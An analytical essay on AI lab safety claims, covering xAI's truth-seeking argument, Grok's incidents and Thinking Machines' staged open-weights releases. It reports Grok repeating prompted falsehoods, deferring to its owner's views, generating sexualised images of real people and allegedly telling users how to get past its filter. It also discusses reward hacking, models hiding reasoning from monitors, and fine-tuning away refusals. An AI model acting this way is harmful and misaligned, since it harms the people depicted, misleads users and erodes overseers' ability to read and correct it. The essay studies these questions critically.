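Musk illustrates the honesty argument with HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In his telling, HAL was ordered to take the crew to a mysterious monolith without letting them learn about it, so it decided to deliver them dead. He first drew a broad lesson from this in 2023, that nobody should give an AI impossible objectives. In 2026 he drew a narrower one, that nobody should make an AI lie.

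Zvi sees HAL as an AI that gave its makers what they asked for, not what they wanted. This reading fits Musk's own version of the plot better. The secrecy made HAL's orders conflict, but the conflict turned deadly because HAL did not care enough about the crew.

Musk has also made a stronger claim. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that "truth and beauty and curiosity" were the most important things for AI, and that forcing an AI to believe falsehoods can make it "go insane" because they conflict with everything else it knows (reported in Newsio, 2025). He cited no experiment, and people often hold contradictory beliefs without becoming violent. A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Rewarding a model for saying things it has reason to think false trains it to separate its statements from its beliefs, and it might then do so on matters more important than politics.

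"Politically correct" is too broad a label for this kind of training, though, because it can cover stating a falsehood, declining to answer, and phrasing something tactfully. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent need not deceive anyone.

Some of Musk's harshest critics accept part of the complaint. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, a companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, agrees that companies' efforts to avoid offence make models evasive and may bias their answers, but denies that this has much bearing on what a superintelligence would pursue. It also argues that a superintelligence that valued truth above everything would be lethal, because happy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

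Musk also prefers truth to morality as a target because he fears the "Waluigi" effect, named after a Nintendo character's evil counterpart, in which a model that has learned to be good can easily flip and become the opposite. He says physics has no opposite. In 2023, Alexander saw little evidence for the effect and noted that a curious AI could also flip and come to prefer dull moon rocks to people. Even if the facts of physics have no opposite, the opposite of reporting them truthfully is lying, which a model can do better when it knows the truth.

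The argument still makes a good case for honest models. Suppose an AI plans to divert a city's electricity to its own experiments, and says so when the engineers ask. Its aims are harmful, but the engineers can switch it off, which they might not have known to do if it had lied. Honesty makes other faults easier to find, so any lab should want it. But it only helps while people can still act on what they learn. Musk doesn't expect that period to last, and after it ends, his case for safety rests on the curiosity argument alone.

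### Truth as a training target

Musk told Patel that a truth-seeking AI should start from assumptions as close to true as possible, avoid contradictions, and draw conclusions with the right probability. This describes good reasoning well enough, but developers can't reward truth directly. They can only reward answers that some checker accepts, and Musk's description leaves out who or what would do the checking.

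At the launch, xAI's researchers proposed starting with mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof, and then extending the method to "fuzzier areas". One of them suggested training on Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X. Musk warned that popularity doesn't make a claim true, since a model trained on what most people once wrote would have repeated that the sun goes round the Earth. By 2026 he preferred physical reality as the test, because a rocket with a design error will blow up.

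That works for rockets but much less well for history and politics, the subjects that prompted the complaint about ChatGPT. For matters of opinion, Musk suggested answers of the form "if you believe this, then that follows". This is sensible, although somebody still has to decide which questions are matters of opinion.

Patel raised reward hacking, where a model earns its reward by cheating, for example by deleting a test that its program fails. Even in engineering, an AI could get the physics right and still mislead people about what it had built, because physical tests check the engine and not the AI's report about it. Musk replied that humans fool each other constantly, and that xAI was working on "debuggers" to trace a mistaken or deceptive thought to its origin. He said Anthropic had done a good job of this. Zvi suspects that Musk wants to train models against the tools that read their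 thoughts, which Zvi calls "The Most Forbidden Technique". The danger is that a model trained this way learns to hide its thoughts.

Training a model to seek truth can backfire if people judge its answers. Suppose a model can answer 1,000 questions correctly, and human raters are wrong about 100 of them. The raters would approve 900 answers if the model gave the ones it thinks are true, but all 1,000 if it gave the ones they believe. Training would then teach the model to say things it has reason to think are false, which is what Musk warns against, whatever the raters' politics.

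It therefore matters a great deal who chooses the raters and the sources. At the launch, Musk suggested that any verified human who wanted to vote on xAI's future should be able to, perhaps for a fee of about $10. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the preliminary prospectus for its share offering, instead describes voting rights that let Musk elect the entire board, which gives him the last word over anyone who decides what counts as true for Grok.

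### Reason and mechanism

Musk was worried about AI long before xAI existed. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about it. At xAI's launch he called for regulation and said a delay of six to twelve months would be worthwhile if it made AGI safe.

Musk still treats the danger of AI as a reason to build it. In August 2026 he told staff at Cursor, a company SpaceX had just bought, that AI would inevitably become impossible to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, thinks this makes no sense. It makes some sense if the first to build an uncontrollable AI can choose its values, as the comparison with a child suggests. But Musk's concern for people has become less clear.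 He told Patel that he was not sure AI was the main risk he worried about, and that the spread of intelligence would be a good thing, "ideally" with humans included. He also called himself very pro-human.

xAI's plan doesn't seem to depend on the safety argument. Without it, the company could still compete with OpenAI, pursue science and sell a chatbot free of what Musk considers liberal bias. Eleven of Musk's colleagues introduced themselves at the launch, and most talked about mathematics, science or useful products. Only Kyle Kosic, an engineer who had worked on GPT-4, mentioned safety by name, and he thought the biggest danger was a monopoly by a couple of companies. When a listener asked whether ChatGPT's politics had been a main motive for starting xAI, Musk did not deny it and went on to discuss HAL. xAI fails the reason test on this evidence, even if Musk's fear is sincere.

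xAI's honesty and curiosity arguments get different results on the mechanism test. Researchers could test the honesty argument now by training a model to repeat acceptable falsehoods and checking whether it deceives people on unrelated tasks more than a model without that training. Nobody can run the decisive test of the curiosity argument until an AI is powerful enough to wipe out humanity, and by then it would be too late to correct a failure. Musk calls the curiosity argument only "the best thing I can think of".

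Musk praises Anthropic's work on the tools he wants, so research on honest models also doesn't obviously require another frontier lab. His remaining reason for a separate company is that competition keeps AI companies honest. A new competitor might well expose a rival's biased answers, but it also speeds up the AI race, and Musk has not explained why the gain in honesty would justify that.

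## What Grok's conduct shows about the truth-seeking argument

xAI has offered Grok to the public since November 2023, so anyone can compare Musk's argument with the way a real model behaves. If training for truth makes AI safer, Grok should be harder than other models to turn into a propagandist, and its honesty should prevent some of the harm that other models do. Grok's record bears on the honesty argument much more than on the curiosity argument, which nobody can yet test.

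### How one sentence can change a model overnight

Several of Grok's worst failures involved its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a user's messages. TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that Grok's prompt described it as "extremely skeptical". A system prompt works like this:

1. An employee writes instructions in ordinary language.
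2. When someone sends Grok a message, xAI's software joins the instructions, the message and any posts Grok is replying to into one long text.
3. The model predicts a reply that fits the whole text. Its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same.
4. If the employee edits a line, every later reply is a response to the edited text.

Changing the parameters requires more training, but an employee can change the prompt for every user at once in minutes and undo the change just as fast.

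A bad reply from Grok may come from the trained model, the prompt, or the posts it was reading. When xAI blames the prompt, it implies that the model's underlying aims were not at fault. That may be true, but it creates a problem for Musk's curiosity argument, which depends on an AI that keeps its aim of understanding the universe without human control. A model that abandons accuracy because of a sentence in its instructions either lacks that aim or holds it too weakly to be relied on. Most labs could reply that they want their models to follow instructions, but Musk can't easily say this because he doesn't expect AI to stay obedient.

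### Unprompted replies about South Africa

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt for the Grok account on X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa without being asked, and IT-Online reported that Grok cited no research or sources. Two days later, xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had violated the company's policies and values.

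Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever edited Grok's prompt bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised to prevent employees from editing the prompt without a review, and to have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

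If xAI's account is right, Grok said these things because somebody told it to give an approved political answer, not because xAI trained it to. Musk accuses other companies of making their models give approved answers. xAI also blamed an unauthorised change in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored some sources. The Decoder (2025) adds that Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll around the time of the May episode, and that xAI had not made clear whether the same edit was responsible.

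### Politically incorrect, if well substantiated

xAI made the next change on purpose. Over the Fourth of July weekend it told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated", as quoted in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Musk announced that the update would make Grok's answers significantly better. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler. That night the Grok account said that xAI was removing the posts and had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan, according to Maginative.

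xAI apologised late on 11 July for what it called "horrific behavior". In the apology, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports, it blamed "deprecated code" (old code that should no longer have been in use) for making Grok susceptible to the posts of X users, including extremist ones. xAI said that it had removed the code and restructured the system. It called the incident isolated and denied that the underlying language model was the cause, according to The Decoder.

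The accounts of the cause don't quite match. NPR describes an instruction that xAI had just added, while xAI describes one it had failed to remove. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) thought that both Grok's training, including how xAI tells it to respond, and the material it gathers had probably played a part.

The July instruction is the closest thing to a direct test of the honesty argument, because it asked Grok to make politically incorrect claims as long as the evidence supported them. Praise for Hitler plainly fails that condition. A likely explanation is that a language model responds to the contexts in which a phrase usually appears as well as to its literal meaning. Online, people who announce that they are about to be politically incorrect often go on to say something bigoted. The prompt also told Grok not to follow mainstream opinion or the media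 blindly, and The Decoder notes that such wording is common in right-wing conspiracy circles. With hostile posts in the same text, a bigoted reply would have been a natural continuation. The instruction seems to have moved Grok towards a different set of approved opinions without bringing it closer to the evidence.

Musk offered a different diagnosis on 13 July, writing that the internet holds a vast mountain of left-wing nonsense, a much smaller mountain of right-wing nonsense, and not much in between. Training data can be slanted, and a developer who cares about truth has to deal with that. It would be better to correct false claims from either side, because adding right-wing errors to balance left-wing ones would produce a model that is wrong in both directions.

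### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after the MechaHitler posts. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up what Musk thought before answering a controversial question, a habit that surprised some experts, according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*.

In *Grok*, Willison (2025) checked the claim himself by asking Grok to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. On his first attempt, Grok searched X for Musk's posts containing the words Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. Willison admitted that the question was an obvious trick. It also has no factual answer, so the test can't show that Grok would consult Musk about a matter of fact.

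xAI confirmed the behaviour within days. In the statement that Willison reproduces, the company said that when a user asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. It also knew that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI changed the prompt and published the new wording.

This episode is stronger evidence about training than the more publicized ones because xAI did not blame a rogue employee or old code. By xAI's account, the model itself concluded that it should adopt its owner's view. A model trained above all to seek the truth might have explained the dispute or declined to give a one-word answer. At the launch in 2023, Musk had suggested handling matters of opinion by setting out what follows from each belief. Nothing public suggests that xAI meant Grok 4 to defer to him. Still, a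 company that trains for truth needs to notice when its model has learned to defer, and in this case outsiders noticed first.

The same statement described another fault. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet, found a viral meme about MechaHitler, and gave that as the answer. The meme had come from the previous version's failure only days earlier. A model that learns about the world from the internet needs some way to discount recent jokes, and an instruction to be truthful doesn't provide one.

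### Sexualised images of real people

By May 2025, some users were asking Grok to undress women in photographs. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni* reports that the practice increased sharply after X added a button for editing any image on the platform, just before Christmas. Users could post a short request under someone's photograph, and Grok would reply publicly with an altered version.

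The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated and posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, or roughly three every second, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. AI Forensics, a nonprofit based in Paris, analysed images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53 per cent showed people in "minimal attire", that 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women, and that 2 per cent appeared to be 18 or younger.

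AI Forensics had Google's Gemini model judge people's ages, and its "18 or younger" category includes some adults. The 23,000 figure is an estimate of sexualised images that seem to show children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes these images as child sexual abuse material, but not all of them would meet the legal definition. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, Grok would have produced more than 2,000 such images in 11 days.

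On 9 January X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers. On 14 January Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors that Grok had made. Later that day xAI announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. xAI applied the block "where it's illegal", according to Reuters' *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*.

The block did not work reliably. Reuters tested Grok in early February and found that it still made sexualised images of people, even when the user warned that those people had not consented. Grok's platform was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Investigators in Virginia used a test account shortly before the state sued in November. Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and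 xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* summarises the state's complaint, which alleges that Grok still sexualised ordinary photographs without asking about consent. When Grok did block a request, it allegedly told the user which words had triggered the filter and helped them get round it.

Honesty would not have prevented any of this. A user who asks for a fake picture knows it is fake, so Grok deceives nobody by supplying one. In a British lawsuit brought by the MP Jess Asato, the company argues that obviously fictitious images cannot breach a person's privacy. Grok lacked concern for the person in the photograph. If its explanations of the filter were accurate, it was being honest with the user in a way that harmed that person.

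### What governments did

Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines acted fastest and got a response within weeks. Larger jurisdictions opened formal cases, most of which have not yet produced a finding.

| Place | Official response | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines | Blocked Grok in January 2026 | All three restored access within about three weeks; Malaysia and the Philippines cited new safeguards or promises of them |
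| United Kingdom | Ofcom, the online safety regulator, opened a case on 12 January; the data protection regulator announced another in October | Ofcom's case is open, with no finding |
| European Union | The Commission ordered X to keep documents about Grok, then opened an investigation in January | Undecided on 3 December |
| France | Investigators searched X's Paris offices in February | Investigating judges took over in May |
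| Ireland | The data protection regulator opened an investigation in February | Police had 244 investigations of their own by March |
| Canada | The privacy commissioner investigated | Found in June that Grok had broken privacy law |
| United States | California began investigating in January; Virginia and Oregon sued in November | No court has ruled on the two states' claims |

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) shows how slowly such a case can move. In October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. It had also found that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X. X immediately fixed this problem, which was not directly related to Grok. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

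In France, the prosecutor asked judges to place Musk, xAI and X under formal investigation after Musk ignored a summons in April, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The inquiry began over alleged abuse of X's algorithms and later expanded to cover sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial.

The open cases have not established guilt, and the complaints in Virginia and Oregon contain one side's allegations. But the results of the repeated tests by journalists and investigators don't depend on how the cases end.

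### The company's defence

SpaceX renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October 2026. The division's fullest reply to the image scandal appears in Gantert (2026), *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes*. The division says that people who made such images deliberately broke its terms and worked around its safeguards, and that it moved quickly to strengthen them. It now screens every prompt and image automatically, suspends or reports offenders, and wants the authorities to prosecute them. SpaceX has also sued at least two people it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material.

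Users share the blame, but this defence is stronger when they have to bypass a tool's safeguards, and in January many only had to ask. Private plaintiffs in California also allege that Grok's "spicy" mode almost always showed women topless, even when the user hadn't requested nudity.

Every lab has incidents, but Grok's are unusually visible because it answers in public, while rivals' mistakes often stay in private chats. Counting scandals would therefore be unfair to xAI. The kind of failure is more telling. In February, May and July 2025, a change to Grok's instructions or code led it to censor sources or repeat political falsehoods, and by July it was hard to call these failures isolated. xAI had claimed to be better than its rivals at avoiding such failures.

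xAI deserves more credit for publishing its prompts. TechYes found that it and Anthropic were the only major AI companies it checked that had done so, and the practice proved useful almost immediately. Reporters could read the July instruction and connect it with what Grok did next. But publication didn't prevent the failure, and a published prompt leaves out the training data, the rewards used in training and the rest of the software. It can reveal a bad instruction without showing whether xAI trained the model to care about truth.

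The speed of the fixes varied with what xAI had to change. It explained the South Africa replies within two days and corrected Grok 4's searches within about a week, mostly by editing text. The image problem persisted for months, and solving it meant restricting a capability that users wanted and some paid for.

None of these episodes shows how often Grok is right in everyday use. To measure that, testers would have to put the same checkable questions to Grok and its rivals, ask political questions from both sides, and count how often each model refuses or simply agrees with the user. They would also have to repeat the test whenever xAI changed Grok's prompt, because a good score without the July instruction would have been a poor guide to how Grok answered people on X that week.

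### Cost and conduct

xAI's handling of Grok's images mostly counts against the company on the cost test. Virginia's complaint alleges that Musk personally pressed staff to loosen restrictions on image and video generation in 2025, when xAI was behind its rivals in market share. It also alleges that the January paywall raised X's revenue from purchases in its mobile app by 18 per cent in one day, while the separate Grok app and website stayed free and produced more graphic material. If xAI had been willing to lose revenue for safety, it could have switched the feature off everywhere until it worked properly.

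xAI did accept some limits. It restricted a popular feature, and published prompts that most competitors keep secret. But it imposed the first after a public outcry and the second after an embarrassment, and publishing a prompt costs little. In July 2026 it also sued Minnesota's attorney general to block a state law that sets penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use of such tools. xAI fails the cost test.

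Staffing is another sign of what a company will pay for. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year, which works out at roughly 28 to 42 million users per safety employee. In November 2025, about a month before the surge in sexualised images, X laid off roughly half of its trust and safety engineers, according to Virginia's complaint. Linda Yaccarino's resignation as X's chief executive, the day after the MechaHitler posts, is the best-known departure but is less informative than these cuts. She ran the social network, did not mention the posts, and wrote that the best was yet to come with xAI.

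xAI kept its promise to publish prompts, at least through July 2025. Its promise to review every change did much less good, since either the July instruction escaped review or reviewers approved it without foreseeing the result. The companies also advertised "zero tolerance" for child exploitation. Virginia alleges that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected exploitation to the national clearinghouse between September and December 2025, but that police initially could not use over 90 per cent of them because xAI had withheld basic user and location data. Vergnolle found that X's annual risk reports to the European Union don't mention Grok, and that one rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

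xAI therefore fails the conduct test too, although a court may yet reject some of the allegations. Musk's broadest promise, a model that seeks the truth above all, is the hardest to check, because xAI has never said what result would count as breaking it.

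## Thinking Machines Lab and safety through openness

SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab* (2025) reported the company's launch on 18 February 2025, about five months after Murati left OpenAI. The lab did not present itself as a safety project. Its safety promises were more modest than Sutskever's or Musk's but more specific, so outsiders can check some of them.

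### Where safety stood in the founding text

The founding text gives the company's aims in roughly this order:

1. Share research openly with other scientists.
2. Build AI that works with people and that they can adapt to their own needs.
3. Build strong foundations, meaning highly capable models, reliable infrastructure, and models that handle images and sound as well as text.
4. Learn by doing, which covers designing research and products together and, after that, safety.

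Thinking Machines argued that the best safety measures combine research with careful real-world testing. It promised to prevent misuse of its released models while giving users as much freedom as possible, to share its methods for building safe AI, and to help outside researchers.

Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, described safety as a core pillar of the lab's mission. That seems generous, given how late safety appears. According to Contrary Research, the three priorities Murati outlined when she announced the lab did not include safety.

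Murati's early recruits included Lilian Weng, a former OpenAI vice-president who had focused on safety. But the former OpenAI employee quoted by Contrary Research gave a different reason for the new lab's appeal, saying that people who liked research were "being forced to do product". By the time the lab launched, Murati had hired about 30 researchers, 20 of them from OpenAI.

### The case for AI that works with people

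Jobs Radar records that the lab once described its mission in job advertisements as advancing "collaborative general intelligence". By July 2026 the mission was to build AI that extends human will and judgment. According to Observer, Murati told an audience in June that AI should not advance on its own and leave civilisation behind, but should be "more like a tandem bike".

Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026) gives the longer argument:

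1. Deciding what AI should do takes knowledge that people acquire through their work.
2. Much of that knowledge is local, unwritten and always changing, so no central organisation can collect it.
3. A few companies train most of today's AI and then freeze it, so it learns little from the people who use it.
4. People therefore need to be able to alter their own models and guide them while they work.

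The second step comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who used it to explain why markets do better than central planning. A shopkeeper who rearranges a display knows things about the customers that nobody has written down. The company accepts that chess and mathematics are different, because their goals are fixed and they contain no hidden knowledge.

The company also believes that typing into a text box and waiting a long time for a response gives people too little opportunity to apply their judgement. It is therefore developing interaction models, which take in sound, video and text continuously, so that a person can interrupt or correct the AI as it works.

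This is a good argument for adaptable AI, but it is mostly about making AI useful. An AI that watched the shop all day might learn the shopkeeper's local knowledge, and then the owner would have less reason to keep the shopkeeper. Hayek's argument shows that AI needs access to what people know, but not that it will always need those people.

The part closest to safety is what the company calls decentralised alignment. The Tribune's *AI should amplify, not replace, human judgment* describes this as letting people and organisations shape models to their own values while maintaining safety, so that a handful of companies do not decide everyone's values and gain too much power. Concentrated power is a danger, but spreading AI widely does not stop a model from pursuing the wrong aims. It also raises the question of who sets the limits when a user's values are harmful.

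The lab's products only partly fit its mission. Its essay objects to AI built for autonomy and discusses the common practice of judging models by how long a software task they can complete alone. Four months later, the company advertised its next model as better "particularly in long-horizon autonomous work". The launch post for its first large model includes a log that appears to show the model retraining itself in about 27 minutes and then switching to the improved version. The company does say that machines should do alone whatever they do reliably, so this is not a flat contradiction, but the lab is supplying the autonomy that customers pay for.

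### The staged path to open weights

Thinking Machines began with Tinker, a tool released in October 2025 for fine-tuning other companies' models. Customers use it to train a model further on their own data without managing the computers. In July 2026 the lab released two models of its own, Inkling on the 15th and Inkling-Small on the 30th. Both have open weights, which means anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters.

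Nobody can undo such a release. The *Inkling* page on Hugging Face, a popular sharing site, hosts an independent copy of the model that would remain if the company deleted its own files. The copy's operator points out that Thinking Machines' acceptable use policy is not part of the licence, and the operator does not require anyone to accept it.

After releasing both models, Thinking Machines explained its reasoning in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It argues that open models let people who know a job shape the AI they use for it, and let outsiders inspect and revise the developer's assumptions. Without open models, the skill of training AI might stay in a few labs. But criminals can download the weights too. The company cites Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic reported had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and had written working attacks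 without human guidance. Giving everyone that ability could help defenders repair software, or help attackers reach systems that nobody has repaired yet. Thinking Machines concludes that releasing weights indiscriminately is not safe.

It proposes instead that developers assess both the model and the world it will be released into. A developer should ask what harm the model could do, how easily people could use it, and what happens if someone removes its safeguards. The developer should also ask whether defenders are ready, such as by checking whether organisations can patch their systems quickly and catch attacks in progress.

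Access would then widen in stages. A few trusted defenders could query the model remotely to find weaknesses before attackers do. Vetted defenders could fine-tune it on the company's computers to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. Until that last step, the company could watch how people used the model and cut off anyone who abused it. The company says each stage should depend on the evidence, and the sequence need not end in open weights.

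If the weights will soon be public, careful attackers may wait until then, since they have little reason to act while the company is monitoring them. The early stages of release are therefore better for giving defenders a head start than for revealing how attackers will behave, and the head start helps only if it lasts long enough for people to repair their systems.

The company also hopes to keep some dangerous knowledge out of models. It argues that much of this knowledge in biology consists of specific protocols and results that a model learns from specific documents. It cites a 2025 paper by O'Brien and colleagues, *Deep Ignorance*, as early evidence that removing such documents before training makes a model worse at dangerous tasks while leaving unrelated abilities intact.

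Thinking Machines calls this an open question, since a model that reasons well might work out what the developer removed. Someone with the weights could also restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model on the removed documents or pasting them into a prompt. The method looks less promising for hacking, which uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

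The company asked whether releasing Inkling's weights would add material risk beyond that of the open models people could already download, rather than whether Inkling was safe in absolute terms. This marginal-risk test covered Inkling's abilities and whether its handling of images and sound, its accessibility, or the ease of customising it might make harmful abilities easier to use.

The test is reasonable for a single decision, because withholding Inkling protects almost nobody if anyone can already download an equally dangerous model. The test also suited Inkling, which the company said was "not the strongest model available today, closed or open" (Fortune, 2026).

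But a series of such decisions can go wrong even if each one looks harmless. If developers ignore any increase in risk below 10 per cent, and each new open model is 8 per cent more dangerous than the last, every release passes, yet the risk doubles after nine. The level of risk also depends on the least careful developer, because once one company releases a dangerous model, the others can release equally dangerous ones. Glover examined this excuse, that an act changes nothing because someone else would do it anyway, and it can produce the spirals he warned about.

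The company could reveal the drift by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do with the open models of July 2026. A rise above that baseline would not always be a reason to stop, since defences may improve too, which is why the company wants to judge society's readiness. But it has not said how to measure it. The company does accept that showing that a model does not advance the most dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient", and that its approach will have to change as its models become more capable.

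The marginal-risk test also stops working if Thinking Machines builds the most capable open model, because there would be no equally capable open model to compare it with.

### How the lab tested Inkling

Before release, Thinking Machines ran three groups of internal tests. The first tested Inkling's knowledge of offensive hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second used direct requests for harmful content and tasks that involved using tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, as text, images and audio. The company said Inkling and Inkling-Small performed in line with other open models on all three.

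Four outside organisations also had early access:

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | Breaches of the company's rules for how the model should behave |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous capabilities in weapons and hacking |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage, and whether the model can tell that someone is testing it |

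These are sensible choices, and the testers covered loss of control as well as misuse. According to the company's own summary, the four testing organisations found no capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models and, where relevant, no meaningfully weaker safeguards.

The most important test for an open model was the company's fine-tuning study. Since anyone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing, the company made versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small that complied with harmful requests, then ran them on the weapons and hacking tests. These versions gave no more help than existing open models.

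This is much better evidence than a count of refusals, but it does not quite test the worst case. The company describes training the models to comply but not training them in the dangerous subjects, and an attacker with the right data could do both.

A model card is a document that a developer releases with a model to report how it made and tested the model. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores on two public safety tests. FORTRESS combines adversarial requests with harmless ones, so a model cannot do well on both parts by refusing everything. StrongREJECT tests whether a model resists harmful requests. Higher scores are better in every column.

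| Model | Weights | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, harmless | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 54.1% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
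| GPT 5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 65.2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

Inkling narrowly had the best adversarial score of the open models, and it rarely refused harmless requests. The StrongREJECT results do little to distinguish the models, because every model scored at least 98 per cent.

These scores measure refusals, which the company says it cannot treat as a lasting safeguard in an open model. Scores for the versions trained to comply would show how much help Inkling could give an attacker, but neither the card nor the later post includes them, so readers have to rely on the company's judgement that the results were comparable to those of other models.

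In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs and the separate training data document almost empty. This is a poor start for a company that promised to share its methods.

The card does disclose that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests presented as role-play or phrased indirectly. It recommends adding a separate filter, such as Meta's Llama Guard. A business with a public chatbot should probably add one, but someone who runs the model to get harmful answers will not.

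### The second generation

Willison noted that the company was holding back Inkling-Small's weights until it had finished testing. The weights came out two weeks after Inkling's. On 5 November 2026, the company went further with Inkling 2 Small and explicitly applied its staged path. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) says customers could use and fine-tune the model through Tinker immediately, but the weights would stay closed until outside testers had finished. The company planned to release the weights the following week.

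This was a real delay for safety, though a short one. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that evidence decides when to move to the next stage, because the company named the week before the tests were complete, which implied that it expected them to find nothing serious. A week also gives defenders very little time to learn from a new model and repair anything.

The tests mattered more than they had in July because the new model was much more capable. Sacra reports that Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, 18 points more than Inkling-Small. In the company's own comparison with four other models, it came second on four of six tests of coding and automated research. It was less suited to conversation. The company said the model was oversensitive to requests about mental health and user safety, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling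 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*.

Later that month the company released Inkling 2 Mini with open weights. The full version of Inkling needs at least eight advanced Nvidia chips. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026) that Mini takes up about 20 gigabytes and runs offline on a laptop. Mini is much weaker than the leading models, but accessibility, one of the company's own criteria, matters most for releases like this.

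Mini also does more of its reasoning where people cannot read it. Most reasoning models write out intermediate steps, which people can check for signs of bad intentions. Mini needs to write fewer steps because it does more computation on each piece of text. It has 24 layers in four blocks of six, and it runs the text through the two middle blocks three times, which amounts to 48 layers of processing.

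To its credit, the company studied how this affects oversight. In a research version with an adjustable number of passes, going from one pass to three more than doubled the length of task the model could handle without written reasoning, from 16 seconds to 37. The written reasoning became shorter, though the company judged it still readable, and results on tests for hidden malicious behaviour did not get noticeably worse. A 37-second limit leaves little room for hidden planning, but performance on a test of successive logical steps kept improving up to ten passes. If larger models adopt the design, people may lose one of the few ways to see what an AI is planning.

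The company's release policy also remains incomplete. In July it listed what it had yet to decide:

- how strong the evidence must be before access widens again
- how to allow for doubt about that evidence
- when a more capable or more easily used model should bring the process to a stop
- how to measure whether society is ready

The company promised a fuller framework with criteria for access and conditions for stopping. At the November launch, it still referred readers to the July post, and it seems to have published no fuller version by early December.

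### Money, departures and votes

Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation, a company that can weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. In July 2025 it raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia, AMD and Cisco. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup* describes a much larger commitment in March 2026, when Nvidia made a "significant investment" of undisclosed size and Thinking Machines agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware, starting in 2027.

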